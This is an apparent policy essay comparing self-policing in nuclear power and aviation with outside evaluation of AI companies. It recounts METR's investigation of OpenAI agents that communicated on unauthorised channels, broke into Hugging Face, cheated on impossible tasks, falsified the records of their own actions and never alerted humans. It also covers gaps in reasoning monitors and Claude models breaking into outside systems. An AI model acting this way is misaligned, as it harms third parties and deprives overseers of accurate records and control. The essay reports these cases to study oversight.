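Less trust is necessary when evidence can be checked any number of times. A mathematical proof is one example, and Strulovici shows that purely self-interested checkers can find the truth in such cases if the rewards are right. A stored AI model is a little like this because a new evaluator can repeat an old test, whereas nobody can re-examine a deleted log or an engineer's spoken warning. Laws that made developers keep old models and test records would therefore reduce the number of people the public has to trust. But somebody would still have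 to confirm that the stored model was the one the company had released.

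## When dangerous industries police themselves: nuclear power and aircraft

Most people who know enough to check a reactor or an airliner work for the companies that build or run them, and the same is true of AI models. In both nuclear power and aviation, the American government has left much of the checking to the companies. The owners of nuclear plants set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and it has a good reputation. Boeing employees approved most of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other.

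### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of the reactors. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation reached the public and nobody died, but the cleanup took 14 years and cost about $1 billion.

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It learned that a similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and survived. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but nobody passed the warning on to Three Mile Island.

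The commission thought the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), relied too much on written rules. It wanted the industry to set its own standards for running plants well and arrange independent checks on whether each plant met them. In December 1979 the plants' owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this.

### Why one plant's accident threatened every owner

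Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on more than 100 interviews, is the best-known account of INPO. The title describes the position of reactor owners after the accident, when the NRC stopped licensing new reactors for about a year and ordered changes at every existing plant, including the well-run ones. An accident abroad can do similar damage. Camacho (2026) notes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the Fukushima disaster of 2011 halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and hastened the closure of Germany's reactors.

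The blogger Devanney puts more weight on the operators' shared fund for large accidents, and calls it a "suicide pact". This probably exaggerates its importance in 1979, when an owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor for each accident. Private insurance covered all the public's claims after Three Mile Island, so the owners never had to contribute. They had much more to lose from new rules and from public hostility. (An owner's share is now more than $150 million per reactor.)

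Rival firms have a selfish reason to police one another when an accident at one hurts them all. Suppose an accident at any plant would cost each of 30 owners $500 million, and one badly run plant has a 1% chance of an accident each year. Every owner expects to lose $5 million a year because of that plant. Inspections that halved the risk would cut each owner's expected loss by $2.5 million a year, or $75 million across all 30. If the inspections cost $20 million a year, no owner would pay for them alone, but all 30 would gain by splitting the bill.

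Each owner would do better still if the other 29 paid, so shared exposure doesn't ensure that an industry will police itself. Shared exposure also gives the owners a reason to hide what they find. If publicity about the bad plant would lead to stricter regulation that cost each owner $100 million, all 30 would want to keep the problem quiet, whether or not they fixed it.

### Inspection by rivals

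For most of INPO's history, a team of about 20 has spent two weeks at each plant roughly every two years. Some work for INPO, and others are on loan from other companies' plants. They watch operators work, read maintenance records and interview staff. A visiting shift supervisor has faced the same temptations to cut corners and knows where to look for signs of it.

The team reports to the company's chief executive in person, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO gathers the chief executives in private and shows them one another's grades. An executive whose plant scored a 4 has to sit among people whose businesses could be ruined by an accident at that plant. Jim Ellis, a retired admiral who used to run INPO, listed this industry pressure and insurance rates among the reasons INPO works.

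The owners insure their plants largely through an insurer they jointly own. It requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. This mostly solves the free-rider problem. Membership is legally voluntary, but an owner who left would find it very hard to insure a plant.

Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But INPO cannot close a plant. It criticised the management of Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, for years, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not make the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. Peer pressure worked much better once the plant was closed and losing money. INPO told the company that its management had failed, and the chairman and the president both left in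 1988.

### Did INPO make the plants safer?

The plants became more reliable. In 1980, the typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, and the country's reactors produced 56% of the electricity they could have made by running constantly at full power. By 2000, the typical reactor had less than one such shutdown a year, and output had reached 88% of that maximum. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's influence and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

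INPO was one of several causes. After the accident, the NRC demanded better training and control rooms, and the operators gained experience. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that the deregulation of electricity markets, together with the sale of many plants to larger companies, was associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the protest movements against nuclear power, whose members had to learn enough engineering and law to identify each plant's faults. These protesters were monitors directly opposed to the industry, since they wanted the plants closed.

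Reliability is also only an indirect measure of safety. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. Even if the risk were one in 5,000 per reactor-year, twice the NRC's target, there would have been about a 41% chance of no meltdown in that time.

They have also had a close call, again at Davis-Besse. In March 2002, workers discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water. INPO's teams had been visiting the plant for two decades. The NRC had considered ordering it to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to save the owner money had strongly influenced that decision.

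### Grades that the public cannot see

People who live near a nuclear plant can't find out what grade INPO gave it. INPO argues that staff would be less frank with visitors if their words might be reported in the press or used in court. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for its copies of INPO reports. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish such material.

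Secrecy does more harm if the regulator relaxes because it trusts INPO. POGO, a watchdog group, complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that the NRC had declared safety problems resolved although plants had not made the necessary changes. It counted 76 important improvements still outstanding, at 62 or more plants. Thirty years later, according to Camacho, Nieh defended a plan for fewer NRC inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Much of the evidence for that culture is in INPO's confidential files. The NRC and INPO also work closely together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on how the country meets its obligations under the nuclear safety treaty.

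Newcomers are a further problem because, until they join INPO's scheme for suppliers, the older owners are exposed to accidents at companies they cannot inspect. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme to build new kinds of reactor had joined. Several others said they might join later, and INPO was already talking to many other developers.

### Boeing's employees as the government's inspectors

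The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of an airliner before airlines can fly passengers in it. For more than 50 years, it has relied on the manufacturers' engineers for part of this work because it can't employ enough specialists itself. At first it appointed these engineers individually and dealt with them directly. In 2005 it created a programme that delegated the work to the companies, which chose the engineers themselves.

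Boeing had about 1,500 of these delegates. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. The delegates depended on Boeing, their only employer, even more than an audit firm depends on any one of its clients.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic majority's staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, describes how the FAA delegated more and more of the aircraft's certification to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before it certified the MAX, it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegation programme was supposed to cover familiar, low-risk designs and leave anything new or critical to the FAA, but the delegated tasks included safety documents on new software called MCAS.

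Boeing needed the MCAS software because the 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It read the aircraft's angle from only one of two sensors, so a single faulty sensor could activate it. That happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

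### What the delegates knew

Four of Boeing's delegates knew years earlier about a test that had shown the danger. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's staff found no evidence that any of the four delegates told the FAA about the test.

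The following year, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact", and a delegate agreed with the plan. Boeing later objected that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS. In 2015 a delegate asked whether one failed sensor could trigger the software, and in 2016 a delegate questioned whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Boeing looked into the second concern and made small changes, but the delegate did not tell the FAA about the concern.

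Some of these delegates saw the right problem and raised it with Boeing, so they were not simply careless or dishonest. Not telling the FAA did not always break a rule, and Boeing's managers stood between most delegates and the FAA's engineers. A conscientious engineer could therefore notice the danger without the regulator ever hearing about it.

The FAA also failed to connect the information it had. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. On other safety questions, FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing.

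Boeing had strong reasons to make the changes look small. Its rival Airbus was already selling a more efficient aircraft, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX. Managers kept a conference-room clock that counted down to the programme's deadlines. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

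The House investigation does not settle whether delegation caused the crashes. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department had concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was basically sound. FAA engineers might have missed the danger too, especially since there were so few of them. But they would have had a better chance of catching it if the people who had seen it had been required to tell them.

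### Who grounded the aircraft

The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash. In December 2018, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had already told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to a similar malfunction, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, but a second MAX crashed three months after the estimate.

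China grounded the MAX the next day, and the European Union and Canada followed before the FAA did so on 13 March. These foreign regulators had relied on the FAA's certification of the aircraft, but they could stop flights without its permission. This separate power gave passengers some protection while the FAA hesitated, though too late for those on the two flights that crashed.

The grounding and its aftermath cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so it had a strong financial reason to avoid the crashes. But its managers evidently did not expect them, and a deadline next month is easier to picture than a disaster that might never happen. Airbus had no comparable reason to worry about Boeing's software, since passengers who feared the MAX could fly on an Airbus. Nuclear plant owners, by contrast, could be hurt by an accident at another owner's plant.

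Airlines are somewhat more like the nuclear owners, because a crash may frighten people away from flying altogether. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, count both aviation and nuclear power among the industries where voluntary groups have been key to improving safety. Self-policing can therefore work in aviation, but Boeing's delegates, unlike these voluntary groups, were approving their own employer's product with no rival taking part.

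### Delegation since the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gave the agency a say in appointing each delegate. Delegates could now contact FAA staff directly, and managers who interfered with their work could face penalties. Before delegating work on critical new features, the FAA also had to check the assumptions behind them, including how quickly pilots would react.

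These reforms match the failures on the MAX fairly well, but they did not change who employed the delegates. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The next month, an expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported that some Boeing employees still feared retaliation for raising concerns. In September 2025, the FAA fined Boeing $3.1 million over events before and after the blowout, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. One Boeing employee had pressured a delegate to sign off a MAX even though the delegate had found that it did not meet the standards. In this case the delegate did the job properly and the FAA found out, but the fine was less than Boeing's sales in an average half hour of 2024.

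The FAA has given back to Boeing some of the work it took over after the crashes. It had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to watch the most important stages of assembly. On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could again issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, citing eight months of consistent production quality.

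Airways pointed out that this power covers individual aircraft, not the approval of a design. When a smaller version of the MAX won approval in August, the FAA (2026) said it had itself done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other new or critical features. This is close to how the delegation programme was originally supposed to divide the work.

### What frontier developers have in common with each

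The two industries differed in whether firms suffered from one another's failures, who employed the inspectors, and whether the inspectors' findings reached someone who would act on them. Both had a regulator that could shut down operations.

| | Nuclear plant owners | Boeing and the 737 MAX | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one firm's accident hurt its rivals? | Severely | Not much, and it may help them | Probably, but rivals may also win customers |
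| Who employs the inspectors? | INPO and other owners | Boeing | The developer, or an evaluator it has usually agreed to |
| What happens to the facts? | The owner's peers see the grades, but the public does not | Delegates often had them but did not have to tell the FAA | The developer mostly decides who sees them |
| Who can stop the activity? | The NRC | The FAA and foreign regulators | No federal licensing body in the United States |

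Frontier developers have some exposure to one another's accidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems in the summer of 2026, other companies also faced demands for outside audits, and six companies signed the White House accord that September. But a developer's customers can switch to a rival in an afternoon, whereas most households in 1979 had to buy electricity from the local utility. A developer may therefore hope to gain more from a competitor's accident than it loses from the new rules that follow.

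Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, but that developers acting separately will do too little to prevent one. Trout would require them to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they jointly own. Each developer would then lose money when another caused a catastrophe, and the insurer could demand inspections, as the nuclear owners' insurer does. Trout accepts that such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless the government steps in. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

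Inspection by rivals would be harder to copy in AI. Nuclear utilities could lend one another engineers because they rarely competed for customers and because a better way to maintain a pump was not much of a trade secret. A visiting engineer from a rival AI company might learn the methods that made the host's model better. There are also very few frontier developers. If three companies took turns inspecting one another, each might write gentle reports for fear of receiving a harsh one in return. Permanent inspectors at an independent institute would reduce both problems, but they would need to know as much as the developers' own staff.

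Novelty also makes oversight harder. INPO's inspectors compare plants that have changed slowly over decades, so they know what a well-run one looks like. The FAA's delegation failed on new software, and frontier developers release new models every few months. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, reports that critics often cite such differences but argues that the comparison can still inform policy. The comparison is more useful for checking whether a company does what it has promised than for judging a danger nobody has seen before.

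The oil industry copied INPO without its independence. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster that year, a presidential commission was considering recommending a similar body for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation. The commission later advised keeping it separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying group. But in 2011 the industry created a Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

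An AI version of INPO would also need the backing of a regulator like the NRC. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, proposed that the federal government examine developers itself from the start. Private verifiers could supplement this work, but only the government could impose binding consequences. The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to have a dangerous general-purpose model withdrawn from the EU market. Foreign regulators might therefore act on an American developer's model before American regulators do, as happened with Boeing.

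The nuclear owners founded INPO only after a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, and they were fortunate that the accident killed nobody. One owner's mistakes had been able to hurt the others for two decades, and an earlier stuck valve at Davis-Besse had shown them what could go wrong.

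## What outsiders have been able to see inside AI companies

A monitor can act only on what it can learn. An engineer had warned colleagues about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, and four of Boeing's delegates knew about the alarming simulator test, but the people who most needed this information didn't get it. Outsiders mostly need an American AI company's permission to learn what happens inside it, since even the new state laws on IVOs give them no right of access. In 2025 and 2026 several companies gave permission, on quite different terms.

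### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results together in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025), while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. This is the closest AI developers have come to acting as monitors with opposed interests, since the two companies compete for the same customers and each gains if the other's models look worse.

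When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, OpenAI found that the Claude models followed an operator's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On hard factual questions, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, whereas OpenAI's models answered more often and made more things up. Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than o3 to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

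OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions. In one test, it replayed conversations that its staff had devised to trick OpenAI's own models, so the test probably favored Claude. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other, but OpenAI otherwise used Claude through the same public interface as any customer. The exercise also covered only models already on sale. A year later, an unreleased research model drove the attack on Hugging Face, and another round of tests on the same terms would not have included that model.

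Outsiders can identify little that the exercise changed. OpenAI reported that most of the weaknesses Anthropic found were ones OpenAI was already working on, and that GPT-5, released earlier that month, improved on several of them. OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and thought shared testing tools would make later rounds easier, but neither company seems to have announced a second one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) lists METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as the company's evaluators, but no rival developer.

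### Six days at OpenAI

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems on 16 July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. On 28 July, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of such incidents, and a day later it agreed terms with OpenAI for one.

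Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Few nonprofits could afford that rate, roughly $67,000 a day. OpenAI also controlled how fast the team could work by limiting how much text the models would process per minute. It raised that limit tenfold between the first visit and the last.

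The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did, why they did it and whether they hid it. Six resembled questions METR had proposed. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. (METR thought it had, because many of the tasks were impossible and this drove agents to look for ways to cheat.) The agreement left out several things a regulator would want to know:

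- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- whether its own investigation and planned remedies were adequate

The investigation also covered only 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

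### Checking for missing evidence

On the first visit, OpenAI gave METR about 280 transcripts, which are records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in. It also supplied the contents of the main message board, where agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging information. METR used the board to test whether the transcripts were complete. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about Hugging Face, and METR could find the agents that wrote only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that METR had records of about 30% of the relevant activity.

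OpenAI then invited METR back and gave it a much fuller set of transcripts, for a total of about 1,300. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and probably identified the agents that wrote six more, which left one unexplained. If agents outside the set had written 5% of all messages, a random 100 would include one or none of theirs only about 4% of the time. OpenAI also supplied the list of messages, so a company could still hide an agent from this check, but it would have to remove that agent from the transcripts, the message list and the other agents' replies.

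The extra transcripts showed METR, on its third visit, that some agents had falsified the record of their own actions, so that a transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these cases were small trials, though it could not rule out subtler ones. Anyone who relies on such transcripts to monitor AI agents needs to know about this, but the public might never have heard of it if the investigation had ended after two days as planned.

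OpenAI deserves credit for inviting METR back. It could have declined, and METR had already offered to publish with the incomplete data if it could describe what was missing.

### What METR added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. It drew partly on METR's work, but METR did not see it beforehand and had no remit to check it. The most useful difference between the two reports is how they treat the agents that refused to join the attack. OpenAI quoted several of them and said that some ethical boundaries could remain active even as the group's behavior got worse. METR counted the agents that took part and found that more than 90% of the 533 already using the board when the attack began quickly joined it. About 700 agents took part in all, and METR found no sign that any of them had tried to alert a human.

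OpenAI disclosed the most embarrassing facts about the company itself, rather than its models. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to a security alert on 27 June that should also have prompted action. OpenAI did not run its software for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests, and later found that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

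OpenAI was candid in publishing all this, and it had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, help validate its findings. But METR's terms excluded who at OpenAI knew what and why nobody acted. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but has to rely mostly on OpenAI to learn how its managers behaved.

After the attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It began requiring monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Most of this would probably have happened without METR, since the attack had already embarrassed OpenAI, which was running its own large investigation.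 METR and Redwood researchers later tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and reported gaps in it.

### The investigators' own doubts

A single transcript could run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three people could read only a small fraction of the evidence. METR gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, where it accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. METR's agents overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR caught these errors but expected there were others, and it could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it.

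OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation, and it suggested changes to structure, emphasis and tone. METR had collected more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30 and had it paraphrase others. METR wrote that it was conscious that its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

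This unusually frank admission shows that refusing a fee does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR needs AI companies to let it in again, much as an audit firm in Gujarat needed the factory to hire it again. A harsh report would put METR's work at risk rather than its income, but its staff presumably care a great deal about that work.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began with METR reviewing reports in which the company argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of AI taking over AI research. METR published its original review alongside an updated one and expected Anthropic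 to change the public report.

The next reviews covered an August 2026 report in which Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also seen examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, and these suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

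Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess its argument but not look for facts it had left out. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. It did neither, though METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. A company that lets such a review appear is behaving well, but readers might not have known about the review if Anthropic had vetoed it.

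Preparing for outside reviewers can also lead a company to find and disclose problems before the reviewers have looked at anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering transcripts that METR had requested, the company noticed a set that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Before METR had looked at any of the files, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

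### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its most extensive visit, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic again gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

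METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

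Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, since helping competitors move faster could increase the danger, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing. METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss.

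Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but many readers would have imagined a number well short of two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

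The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

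### Candid findings on the company's terms

METR's three examinations in the second half of 2026 gave it very different views of the companies.

| | OpenAI's agents (August) | Anthropic's risk report (October) | AI research at Anthropic (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the company | Six days | None | Eleven weeks |
| What METR used | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and talks with nine researchers | Anthropic's internal report | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
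| What the company could do to the text | Redact non-public information | Redact anything or veto publication | Redact non-public information |
| What it removed | Some details, including how the main model was trained | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

As METR gained deeper access, the public could see a smaller share of what it saw. This is partly unavoidable, because deeper access exposes an evaluator to more confidential information. But the public then has to trust the evaluator more, because other experts cannot examine the evidence and disagree. That is a real drawback here, since METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

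Judging by this record, voluntary access seems to work better than a cynic would expect. Companies let METR publish that agents had falsified their records, that a safety argument was inadequate and that a carefully worded public statement had understated the pace of research. METR's work looks nothing like the false reports of the hired auditors in Gujarat. But researchers discovered how lenient those auditors were only by re-testing the same plants. METR's reports appear candid, but their accuracy is harder to judge because nobody has repeated the work with the same access.

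The other reading is that companies release bad news they can tolerate and keep outsiders away from the rest. We cannot rule this out from the record, because it consists entirely of examinations that companies agreed to. METR helps somewhat by disclosing that it has redacted material, since in Milgrom and Roberts's model people can draw conclusions from silence only if they know that evidence exists. However, assuming the worst about every gap would often be wrong, because companies have honest reasons to protect trade secrets. The exclusions from the OpenAI investigation are more worrying than most of the redactions, because nobody independent has weighed the evidence on the questions the company ruled out at the start, whereas an evaluator has already weighed the redacted evidence.

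### Are the evaluators independent?

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR refuses payment for its assessments, so it avoids the most obvious conflicts of interest. METR notes on its website that it does accept free use of the companies' AI models. The theft earlier in 2026 targeted one of its keys for this use.

Personal ties are harder to avoid. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, by the pseudonymous writer SE Gyges (2026), concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

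Gyges is right about authority. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic has since given six METR employees equipment and desks in its offices, but can still require them to redact sensitive findings. Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave. The objection about social ties is weaker as a prediction, because METR published several unwelcome findings about Anthropic in the two months after Gyges wrote. Friends can still share blind spots, and evaluators who think about risk much as the company's staff do may not ask the questions a hostile outsider would.

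### Looking at a moving target

Even an independent evaluator with full access might not know what to look for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature. Cotra had helped investigate OpenAI for METR but was writing in a personal capacity. An accountant checks a company's figures against settled rules, but AI companies do not make standard safety claims that anybody could check the same way, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of good behaviour only because it learned in training to pass such tests.

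Cotra proposed publishing the evidence so that many people could argue about it and standards could develop. Anthropic's redactions about six weeks later show how difficult that will be, because the most informative facts about a company's progress are often the ones its competitors would most like to have.

Outside evaluations are also usually out of date by the time they appear. Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's last review of it appeared 16 weeks after that date, on 5 November. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in those weeks as it once made in about seven months. Embedded staff should shorten the delay, but they would have to report before finishing their work.

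Some outsiders don't need an invitation to see part of what an AI company does. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's own records showed about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which helped METR confirm when the attack ended. Hugging Face could see only what reached its own servers, and only after the agents had broken in. But OpenAI could not redact what Hugging Face found, and the public learned of the attack four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents.

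## Does the constitutional analogy hold for AI companies?

On 29 September 2026, nearly eleven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, leaders of six technology companies met President Donald Trump at the White House and promised to have their safety controls checked. Trump called the document they signed "almost like a constitution", according to *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying Newsweek's report. The comparison has some basis, because the document sets several monitors over the same conduct. Whether they could restrain a company as rival branches restrain a president depends on the six conditions drawn from Madison: separate appointment, secure pay, power to block, a motive to use that power, knowledge, and an outside final judge.

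### What the companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long, with a second page for signatures. ("Super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out.) Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checking they agreed to set up:

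1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
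4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

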